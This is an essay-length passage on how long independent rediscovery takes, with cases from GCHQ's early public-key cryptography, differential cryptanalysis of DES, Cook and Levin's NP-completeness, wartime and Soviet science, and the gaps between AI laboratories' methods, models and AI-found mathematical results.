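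*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) described a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two prime numbers and tells the sender only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N and transmits the remainder after dividing by N. With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15, and the message 2 becomes 8, because 2 to the 15th power is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. Someone who knows the two primes can easily recover the 2, but anyone else has to find the primes first, which is extremely slow when N is large. The RSA method, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described at MIT in April 1977, is the same except that the sender can use powers other than N. Ellis calls the differences superficial.

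Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found two more methods. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes one in which the two sides pass a message back and forth three times. Williamson later thought of a simpler scheme. Each side raises a shared number to a secret power, sends the remainder to the other, and raises what it receives to its own secret power. Both then have the same number, which they can use as a key. The American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this scheme in November 1976, a few months after a conference paper that introduced the general idea of public keys.

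| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Practical method based on prime numbers | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written up 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

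The last gap is the least certain. Ellis says that Williamson wrote up the scheme long after he thought of it, so the true gap could be a couple of years. But the write-up is dated two months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper, and Ellis's memory is the only evidence that Williamson had the idea before that paper.

The evidence that the Americans worked independently is fairly good. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reports that experts accept GCHQ's claims, and The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* covers the agency's later release of two papers from 1970. The main doubt comes from Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*,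 which mentions many anecdotes of ideas in number theory leaking between secret and open research, in both directions. As far as the published record shows, none of them concerns these three discoveries. The American National Security Agency (NSA) has also sometimes claimed that it had public-key cryptography early. If that is true, the gap between the first two discoverers could be shorter than six years.

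Schneier argues that the British found the mathematics but missed its significance, since they did not see it as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures. The point about keys is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with the armed forces' trouble in managing them. Ellis concedes that nobody at GCHQ anticipated another kind of public-key scheme, based on the "knapsack problem", which Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in October 1977, more than seven years after Ellis's proof.

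The number of people looking seems to have mattered a lot. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while researchers working openly took ten months to find a method after Diffie and Hellman's first paper.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Ellis promised to mention only techniques that were already public, so his history would leave out any GCHQ discovery that nobody outside has made since. We can therefore count gaps only for secrets that somebody else also discovered.

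### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, was a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for banks and other civilian users. It scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker obtains the encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Mixing in the key doesn't change the difference between the two messages, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. Some differences come out of an S-box much more often than others, and with enough pairs these patterns reveal the key.

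Biham and Shamir described the attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, a report dated 19 July 1990. Shamir had also helped to invent RSA, so he was a second discoverer in both fields. This suggests that few people were likely to rediscover what cryptographers working in secret knew.

Four years later Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers had known about the attack by 1974. He wrote that they called it the "T attack" and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they decided not to publish their design rules, because the rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers. The gap is sixteen years if we count to Biham and Shamir's report, or fourteen if we count to 1988, when Biham and Shamir began working on the idea.

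A historian who had only the published papers would have put the gap between discoveries at two years or less. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir did. Biham and Shamir knew den Boer's work, so these discoveries were not all independent.

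It is harder to say whether Biham and Shamir were fully independent of IBM, because DES was public and its design contained clues to IBM's secret. They list five design rules for the S-boxes that people outside IBM already knew, and three of them match rules that Coppersmith later explained as defences against the attack. One is that changing a single input bit must change at least two output bits. These clues should have shortened the gap, but researchers had studied DES intensively for over a decade without working out what the rules were for.

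IBM's defences in DES may also have hidden the attack's value. In 1990 the attack needed about 2^58 steps against the full DES, more than trying every key, whereas Biham and Shamir found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break. Anyone who had tried the attack on DES in the early 1980s would probably have got a discouraging result. IBM's success in protecting DES may therefore explain part of the sixteen-year gap, which might have been shorter if IBM had never known of the attack.

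### Cook, Levin and NP-completeness

Some discoveries stayed hidden because of politics and language rather than deliberate secrecy. For many problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but finding one seems to require trying an enormous number of possibilities. An *NP-complete* problem is one of these problems into which all the others can be translated, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Stephen Cook published the idea in 1971, and Leonid Levin found it independently in the Soviet Union.

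| Stage | Levin | Time after Cook's 1971 paper |
|---|---|---|
| First universal problem noticed | After 1965, exact date unknown | Possibly earlier than Cook |
| Seminars in Moscow and Leningrad | 1971 | Less than a year either way |
| Journal received the paper | 7 June 1972 | About a year |
| Publication | 1973 | About two years |

*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) was published with its receipt date, and *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) is the source for the seminars. Trakhtenbrot, a Soviet mathematician who heard Levin speak in 1972, was writing partly to correct the record for Western readers.

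Levin nearly didn't publish his NP-completeness result. He later recalled in *Hardness of Search Problems* that he thought the problems too narrow to be worth a paper and was trying to extend the result to more popular ones. He was also in trouble with the authorities and feared a ban on publishing, so in the spring of 1972 he made a deal with his teacher, Andrey Kolmogorov, who would support a paper Levin wanted to publish if he added this result to it. Without that deal, historians might well have credited NP-completeness to Cook alone.

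There is little reason to doubt that Levin worked independently. Soviet readers could not get the proceedings of the new conference where Cook's paper appeared, and according to Trakhtenbrot the paper reached the country no earlier than 1973. In March of that year, the audience at a Soviet conference on complexity had still not heard of it. Levin also took a different route from Cook, and his paper cites a long Soviet debate about whether brute-force search (*perebor*) can be avoided.

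Trakhtenbrot describes a longer gap in the same field. In 1969 his colleague Dekhtiar proved a conjecture of Trakhtenbrot's about machines that get answers to certain questions in a single step. The proof implies that, for some of these machines, finding a solution is harder than checking one. Three Americans, Baker, Gill and Solovay, announced that result in 1975. Trakhtenbrot admits that neither he nor Dekhtiar was asking the Americans' question, so under Patinkin's stricter rule for what counts as a discovery, this would not be a multiple. If we count it, the gap is six years.

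### Comparison with open science

The average gap between rival protein structures is 0.36 years. The gap for the basic idea of public-key cryptography is about eighteen times as long, and the gap for differential cryptanalysis is more than forty times as long. The protein archive could not have recorded either of these longer gaps. The NP-completeness gap is about as long as the average gap between rival patent filings, 0.94 years, even though the Soviet border would have allowed a much longer one.

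That range is roughly what a constant rediscovery rate would produce. With the average wait of seven and a half years estimated from the protein data, one discovery in eight would be made again within a year, and about 15% would still not have been after fourteen years. This is only a plausibility check, because the cases come from different fields and we know about them only because they became famous.

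### Science divided by the First World War

Whole communities cut off from each other provide a larger sample. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when World War I split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp around Germany. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues. In papers from 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930, scientists' citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from their home country.

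Scientists seem to have cited fewer enemy papers because they hadn't seen them, rather than because they refused to cite them. Iaria and colleagues tested this by looking at citations to prewar enemy research, which everyone had already seen, and those didn't fall disproportionately.

They then measured whether the two camps kept working on the same topics. They translated paper titles into English and statistically compared each title with the most similar ones from home and from abroad. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by half a standard deviation relative to similarity to papers from home, while similarity to papers from allied countries did not fall significantly. Clancy adds that the two sides' work became less similar in each year of the war, and that this decline stopped once journals circulated again, but the similarity did not fully recover.

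After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had relied on research from the enemy camp, fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists, who had relied on research from home. If each camp had soon made the other's discoveries for itself, we would expect output to have held up and the two camps' work to have stayed similar. Scientists who depended on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3%. The most important results seem to have been the hardest to replace, although they ought to have had the most scientists competing to find them.

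But the comparison removes far more than one discoverer. In 1916 the war cut German chemists off from all French and British chemists, including any rivals close behind the winner. If half the people able to solve a problem were in each camp, losing the other camp would double the wait, while losing one team among ten would lengthen it by only about a tenth. The war also changed what governments wanted from scientists, and both sides recruited chemists to work on poison gas. Iaria and colleagues still found that productivity fell when they excluded chemists from one check, but that check measured how much scientists produced, not which topics they worked on.

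Similar titles also show only that papers share a subject, not that they share results. Part of the similarity before 1914 must have come from scientists following up foreign papers. When that stopped, titles would have drifted apart even if each camp could have made the other's main discoveries within a few years. A one-year delay in the post would also have reduced output for a time, however long rediscovery took.

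### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer. The government opened letters from abroad, controlled travel and required permission to publish. After a political campaign against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), counted papers by field in the last years of the Cold War. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but the ratio of Soviet to American papers was 1.4 in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

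They attribute most of the difference to which founders each country happened to have. Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up a new area of geometry. The United States had no equivalent pair and did much less in their subjects. John Milnor and Raoul Bott, however, started an American tradition in topology that nobody matched in the Soviet Union. As late as the 1980s, Soviet mathematicians did little algebraic geometry, which a 1961 American report had called their weakest field.

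Some of what Soviet mathematicians knew was valuable to Americans. Clancy repeats a 1990 newspaper story about Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A visiting Soviet mathematician, Reshetikhin, came from a community that had worked a lot on such problems. The story suggests that Americans waited decades for at least one result.

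The field counts are weaker evidence of long waits than they look, because they measure how many people worked on a subject, which depended partly on politics. Lawrence Shepp, who worked at Bell Labs and knew Soviet colleagues, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was dangerous in the Soviet Union because it meant handling sensitive data. Soviet researchers may have taken a long time to match American results in statistics because few dared to work on the subject. We can infer little from such a delay about how long the wait would be if one American team had never existed.

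The isolation was also incomplete, particularly for ideas moving from the West to the Soviet Union. Trakhtenbrot learned about Claude Shannon's work on switching circuits from a colleague's letter in the 1950s, and he took up another idea after reading about it in a Western survey published in 1961. Soviet mathematicians could therefore learn about some American discoveries without having to make them independently. If we mistake that for independent rediscovery, we will underestimate the gaps between discoveries.

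After 1990, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' published less, that the newcomers' papers roughly made up the loss, and that the total showed no sign of having grown much. This is harder to interpret. American mathematics should have surged if the newcomers had brought decades of unknown and important results, so the finding could mean that the hidden results were less valuable than the story about Diaconis suggests, or that the Americans already had their own ways of reaching the same ends. It could also mean only that journals had a fixed number of pages and universities a fixed number of jobs, which would hold down the number of papers however good the new ideas were. Clancy notes that, at the low rates of simultaneous discovery in open science, most Soviet ideas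 would have been unknown in America if the two sides had been completely isolated, but he doesn't claim to know whether they were.

### Inventions that came late

Another way to look for long delays is to ask how early an invention could have been made. In 2026 Brian Potter had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. Of these, 64% were invented within 50 years of their earliest plausible date, 18% between 50 and 100 years after it, and 18% more than 100 years after it.

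Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) uses the airplane as an example of how long an invention takes to appear once it is possible. Powered flight needed an engine that was strong for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880, so someone could plausibly have flown in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, perhaps fifteen years after that. Marginal Revolution concludes that people usually invent useful things quite quickly once they become possible.

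The dates depend on the model's judgement and could be wrong in either direction. Claude was presumably trained on accounts of how each invention was made, so it may treat the inventor's own materials as necessary when a cruder version would have worked, which would make the delay look too short. It may also overlook a requirement that was not yet available, which would make the delay look too long. People who examine well-known late inventions closely often find an obscure requirement that arrived later than expected, so some of the 18% may not be late. Estimates that can easily be wrong by decades are good enough to tell a delay of fifteen years from one of three hundred, but not one year from ten.

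Potter's delay runs from the date an invention became possible to the date someone first made it, while the wait runs from that first invention to the next one. Even a perfect estimate of the delay would therefore not measure the wait. The two would have the same average if people had started looking on the day the invention became possible and had succeeded at a steady rate from then on, but usually they didn't. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention needs a market as well as the technical means. For example, a machine might have become possible in 1700 but been wanted by nobody until 1850, when ten engineers set to work. If the first finished in 1855 and the second in 1856, the delay would be 155 years and the wait one year.

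The reverse can also happen, with a short delay and a long wait. Someone with an unusual combination of skills may make an invention a year after it becomes possible, when otherwise it might not have been made for decades.

The list also favours quick inventions among recent ones. Something that became possible in 1950 can be at most 76 years late if it is invented in 2026, and if nobody has invented it yet, it isn't on the list. "Quickly" is also measured on a historian's timescale here. Fifty years is about 140 times the average gap between rival protein structures, so an invention that was quick by Potter's standard could still have been delayed by anything from a few months to several decades.

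## Gaps between AI laboratories

Ideas in AI can be dated far more precisely than the steam engine, because most researchers post their papers on a public preprint server that records the day. They usually do this soon after finishing a paper, often months before a conference accepts it. By those dates, the best-known independent discoveries in AI are a few weeks apart, compared with four months for the rival protein structures.

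### Four methods with more than one inventor

The table gives the day on which each team first made its work public.

| Method | First team | Later teams | Gap from the first | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders | Kingma and Welling, 20 December 2013 | Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Strong |
| Flow matching | Liu, Gong and Liu, 7 September 2022 | Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 30 September; Lipman and others, 6 October | 23 and 29 days | Strong |
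| Speculative decoding | Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 30 November 2022 | Chen and others, 2 February 2023 | 64 days | Fair (same parent company) |
| Sparse autoencoders for interpretability | Cunningham and others, 15 September 2023 | Bricken and others, 4 October 2023 | 19 days | Weak (shared plan) |

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one of which turns an image or other data into a short random code while the other turns the code back into data. Training such a pair was difficult because nobody can calculate how a small change to a network would have altered a random draw. Both teams got round this by writing the code as

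z = μ + σε,

where the first network produces μ and σ, and ε is noise that doesn't depend on the network. The rest is ordinary arithmetic, so the usual training methods work. Kingma and Welling were in Amsterdam and Rezende's team was at DeepMind in London. In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling wrote that the other team had worked independently. Twenty-seven days is also very little time to read a rival's paper, derive the method, run experiments and write them up.

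Flow matching generates images by moving random noise, step by step, towards something realistic. To train the network, researchers take a sample of noise x₀ and a real image x₁, pick a point between them,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and have the network predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀. Liu, Gong and Liu wanted straight paths so that generation would take fewer steps. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden also allowed curved paths, and Lipman's team showed that the older diffusion models are a special case. All three papers appeared at ICLR 2023, a large machine-learning conference with a submission deadline in late September 2022. Lipman's team must therefore have had a nearly complete paper within about three weeks of the first one, which makes copying very unlikely.

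Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model without changing the probabilities of its outputs. A small, fast model drafts several words, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as writing one. If the small model gives a word probability q and the large one gives it p, the program keeps the word with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the words to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large one did. Suppose the large model would write "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, and the small one would write them 80% and 20% of the time. The program keeps three quarters of the drafts of "cat", so "cat" appears 60% of the time. It keeps every draft of "dog" and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog", so "dog" appears 40% of the time.

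Chen's team at DeepMind acknowledged that the earlier paper had the same core idea and wrote that they had worked on it concurrently and independently. But the earlier paper came from Google Research, which had the same parent company as DeepMind, and both teams could build on a 2018 Google paper about drafting several words at a time. A group from Peking University and Microsoft had also described drafting and checking in March 2022, for translation systems that always choose the likeliest word. If that counts as the same discovery, the first gap is eight months instead of two.

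A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of a language model's neurons as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for one understandable concept. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|,

where x is the activity, x̂ is the reconstruction and the f_i are the strengths of the dictionary entries. The second term penalizes using many entries at once. Cunningham's team applied this to small open models, and Bricken's team at Anthropic split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 entries.

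These two teams had known each other's direction for about a year. Anthropic researchers had raised the idea of a learned dictionary in September 2022, and Lee Sharkey, later one of Cunningham's co-authors, published early tests of sparse autoencoders that December. The 19-day gap shows how close together the two groups finished writing up a roughly shared plan. It is almost no evidence of how long someone who had read neither group's work would have taken to think of the idea.

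### Why the recorded gaps are so short

The second team came an average of 33 days after the first in these four cases. The window in AI is short, so a much longer gap would be surprising however long the typical wait is. Without preprints, a finished paper would stay hidden for three to six months during review, and for years if reviewers kept rejecting it. Suppose the average wait for some kind of idea is two years. Under the constant-rate model, 22% of such ideas would have a rival if the window were six months, but only 4% if it were one month.

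A team that sees its result in somebody else's paper has a strong reason to post its own work that week, much as Darwin did. Conference deadlines also bunch papers' dates together, since hundreds of teams finish in the same few days whether or not their ideas are related.

Documents seldom show what people learned in conversation. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers often move between the large laboratories. A researcher who changes jobs still knows which experiments worked, even without taking any files. The new employer may then develop a method with no paper to cite, and outsiders will take it for an independent discovery.

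The choice of cases probably matters most. The four methods are in the table because people remember that they had more than one inventor. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017, has no known second inventor and so has no row. Counting ideas with a single inventor would require a list of important AI ideas chosen without regard to how many inventors each had.

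The nearest thing to that is *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. It uses a method that Kim and colleagues developed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). The method represents each paper by a list of numbers that summarizes the later work citing it, then finds pairs whose numbers are unusually close. Kim and colleagues found 18,417 candidate papers. They checked 80 by hand and counted a discovery as independent if the paper mentioned its counterpart.

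For ICLR, filtering reduced 483,809 pairs to 162 candidates, of which four were on the same topic. By this method, simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. Preprints may hide some of them. A second team that has read the first team's preprint will usually cite it, so the two discoveries look like one paper building on another.

The filter probably removed many other simultaneous discoveries. A check of the raw pairs put the share of true ones at 0.20%. If that holds for the whole pool, there were about 970, six times as many as the filter kept. The study also covers only one conference, and of the four methods in the table, only flow matching had all its papers there in those years. Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder work on its own website, and DeepMind's speculative decoding paper is a preprint. So AI may well have fewer recorded multiples than physics,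 but that wouldn't show that its ideas are harder to rediscover.

### Ideas that waited for years

Some AI ideas have much longer gaps, nearly always because few people noticed the first publication. In June 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a new activation function, the rule an artificial neuron uses to turn its input into an output. Their function multiplies the input x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). ICLR rejected their paper. Another team proposed the same function about eight months later, in February 2017. In October 2017, sixteen months after the first proposal, Google researchers found it with an automated search and named it Swish.

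The gap was longer for backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 thesis, David Parker and Yann LeCun had each reached it by 1985, and it became famous only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986. As with Mendel's work, the later discoveries came close together and long after the first, in this case by about a decade.

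Diffusion models make images by learning to remove noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in March 2015, but the images were poor. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method by another route in July 2019, and in June 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues made diffusion competitive with the best image generators. Ho's team built on the 2015 paper, so the five years between them were the time a published idea took to become useful rather than a gap between independent discoveries.

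Sometimes several teams all reach an idea years after it became possible. Speculative decoding needs a large language model, a smaller one and some simple probability, and OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes by the end of 2019. Someone could have published the exact method then, three years before two teams published it 64 days apart. Few people had to pay to run very large models in the meantime, which probably explains the delay. Once more people did, more than one team looked for savings. The wait for an idea like this depends heavily on the starting date. It was years from 2019, but perhaps weeks from late 2022.

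### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept most of the training method secret, but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, and charts showing that the model's accuracy in mathematics rose with more training and with more time to think.

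The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days later. It released DeepSeek-R1, with a paper explaining the method, on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented Kimi k1.5 the same week. Both companies had trained a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers, and both reported doing so without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders suspected o1 relied on.

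The four months between OpenAI and the two Chinese companies are a follower gap. The few days between DeepSeek and Moonshot are closer to a gap between independent discoveries, because neither could have used the other's paper. But both had read OpenAI's announcement, so they were likely to finish close together however long the idea would have taken them without it. The same was true of the patent rivals who had heard the same conference talk.

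To see what o1 contributed, we can split the wait into the time until a team decides to try and the time it then needs to succeed. The follower gap measures only the second part, and only if the team started when it heard the news. DeepSeek probably had a head start, since in February 2024 it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1 and had tested it on mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published a method of rewarding verifiably correct answers in November 2024, though not for long chains of reasoning. Because several groups were this close, the wait without o1 would probably have been longer than four months but is unlikely to have lasted many years.

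Reinforcement learning on language models had disappointed many people, and a company that put thousands of chips into a large run risked getting no useful result. OpenAI's charts greatly reduced that risk by showing that the method could work, without revealing how. A published fix for a security flaw reveals more, because it also shows where to look. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

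### How far behind open models are

The most regular measurements of follower gaps cover *open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the numbers that make up the network. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

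| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Counting back 130 days from DeepSeek-R1 gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview.

The length of the gap depends on the dates one chooses, as it did with Darwin and Wallace. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot launched its model on 24 October, 53 days later, and released the weights on 4 November, after 64 days. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. On that day Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

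The lag also depends on the test. On the overall capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train models on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate for the models it covered.

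These lags don't measure gaps between independent discoveries, because Moonshot's engineers can read American papers, use American models and see which abilities customers pay for. They may also have used *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this. According to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), Moonshot replied that the advance in Kimi K3 came from its own changes to the network's design and training. She Zongming adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is weak evidence for Moonshot's account, since a company could have collected the answers earlier.

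Even without distillation, a matching score wouldn't mean that Moonshot had found the same ideas as Anthropic. A laboratory can reach a score with different methods, or with more computing power and no new idea. The measured lag also depends on public release dates, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model of that strength in June and released it in September, Moonshot was five months behind in November rather than two.

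### Results that AI models found

In 2026 AI models began to produce major results in mathematics, some of them in pairs. The clearest pair concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from about 1999 on how hard certain problems are. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of conditions, each involving three of n yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis held that it must always grow in proportion to n. A method that took 2^√n steps, for example, would refute it.

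On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Its paper is dated 25 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) was posted at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, still the evening of the 26th in San Francisco. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs, Natalia Samoilova (2026) reported for the Russian science site N + 1.

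The two results were published a few hours apart, but OpenAI has not said which day its model found the proof, so it is unknown which discovery came first or by how much. The short gap between publications probably doesn't reflect the pace of the research, because Anthropic's paper mentions OpenAI's result and may have been published that night because of it.

The two companies describe their discoveries as independent, and there is no sign that they were not. Word of OpenAI's results could still have reached Anthropic, because OpenAI had asked outside experts to organize groups to study them and to advise on their release, so some people outside the company knew before 26 October. Anthropic's phrase "no human input" describes how Claude found the algorithm, not why anyone gave it this problem in mid-October. But the hypothesis was one of the best-known conjectures in the field, and a laboratory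 testing a strong new model would hardly need a rumour to try it.

Human researchers had failed to settle the question for about 27 years. If discoveries came at a steady rate of one every 27 years, the chance of a second within ten days of the first would be about 0.1%. The rate must have risen sharply shortly before October 2026, and the obvious cause is that two companies had built models strong enough to settle the question. In this case the short gap does imply a short wait. Anthropic had the result ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so without OpenAI the public would have waited only until Anthropic finished writing it up.

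In *An elementary refutation of ETH* (28 November 2026), the mathematician John D. Cook described a simpler refutation that had appeared within a month of the first two. Because those two were already public, the timing of the simpler one doesn't show how long anyone would have needed to find the first refutation.

Independence is much harder to judge for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. There was a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September and announced a week later that its model had proved that solutions can break down. The Next Web reports that the run took 88 hours and used about 10,000 AI agents working at once.

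The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using a method to break a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of their approach, which the company denies. He had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and he asked the company whether its model had been trained on those sessions. Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that he got no answer to that question, does not know whether OpenAI used the data, and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

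The dates cannot settle whether the two teams worked independently. When a proof took years, two results in the same month were good evidence of separate work, because a rival who heard a rumour in August could not have finished in September. With a run of 88 hours, a hint about the right method could be enough for a rival to finish before the first team has written its paper. Strictly, the two teams solved related problems rather than the same one, so a careful historian might not count this as a multiple discovery.

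Some mathematicians have already changed their behaviour. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent reports being scooped by a group using AI, and another has become afraid to share unfinished work after AI announcements killed collaborators' papers. A third says that people used to ask around before starting a problem, to avoid competing. If researchers stop asking, more of them will unknowingly work on the same problem. Historians would then record more independent discoveries even if the ideas had become no easier to find.

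AI models found these results, but the results are not advances in how to build AI. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't by itself make a language model stronger. The question was also famous and precisely stated, so anybody with a good enough model could try it, and a computer could check the answer. An engineer looking for a better way to train models has no list of such questions and may need months of expensive experiments to know whether an idea works. The pair of refutations is good evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were of similar strength in October 2026, but weak evidence about how soon one company would think of the other's training methods.

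The most recent pair was announced on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, and different flaws in different systems would not be a multiple discovery.

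Secret findings are less subject to truncation than published ones. As with GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography, neither company's discovery could stop the other's search, so a gap of years was possible. Both findings date from "recent months", so the gap is short, though no publication rule forced it to be. Selection still plays a part, because if only one company had found something, there would have been no joint statement and the public might never have heard of it.

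The statement also changes the conditions for later attempts, because other laboratories now know that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, that AI models can find them, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share them. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If model strength matters most, an adversary's delay would depend mainly on how far its models lag. That lag is about three to seven months when measured against public models, and longer against the unreleased models that made these discoveries.

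## Converting a wait into months of AI progress

Suppose a laboratory publishes an AI idea that another team would have published three months later. The idea may put the field ahead by three months, by less, or not at all, depending on what it lets people do.

### Ideas that later work needs

Sometimes nobody can take the next step without a particular idea. The Transformer is probably the closest example in AI. Paul Christiano led early research at OpenAI on training models with human feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls trying the method in mid-2017 on an LSTM language model, the design that came before the Transformer. The results weren't promising enough to scale up, and his team published work with language models only after the Transformer came out.

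If an idea like this arrives three months late, the work that depends on it also starts three months late, so the wait is an upper limit on the advance. The advance is usually smaller because the rest of the field keeps moving. Companies go on buying chips and collecting text, so a team that gets the idea late can skip the small models and start with a big one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that if an idea's benefit grows with computing power, a later discovery brings a larger benefit on the day it is made. This makes up part of the lost time at once.

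### Ideas that save computing power

Most ideas only make training or running a model cheaper. The field could have reached the same point without them by spending more or waiting for other improvements, so the size of the saving is a second limit on how far an idea can advance the field.

Let G be the efficiency gain, meaning the factor by which the idea cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Let g be the factor by which the whole field's efficiency improves in a year. After m months the field has gained g^(m/12) without the idea. Setting that equal to G and solving for m gives

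m = 12 × ln G / ln g.

With an idea that has G = 1.2, 100 units of computing power can do what used to take 120. If the field improves threefold a year, the idea equals 12 × ln 1.2 / ln 3, or about two months of ordinary progress.

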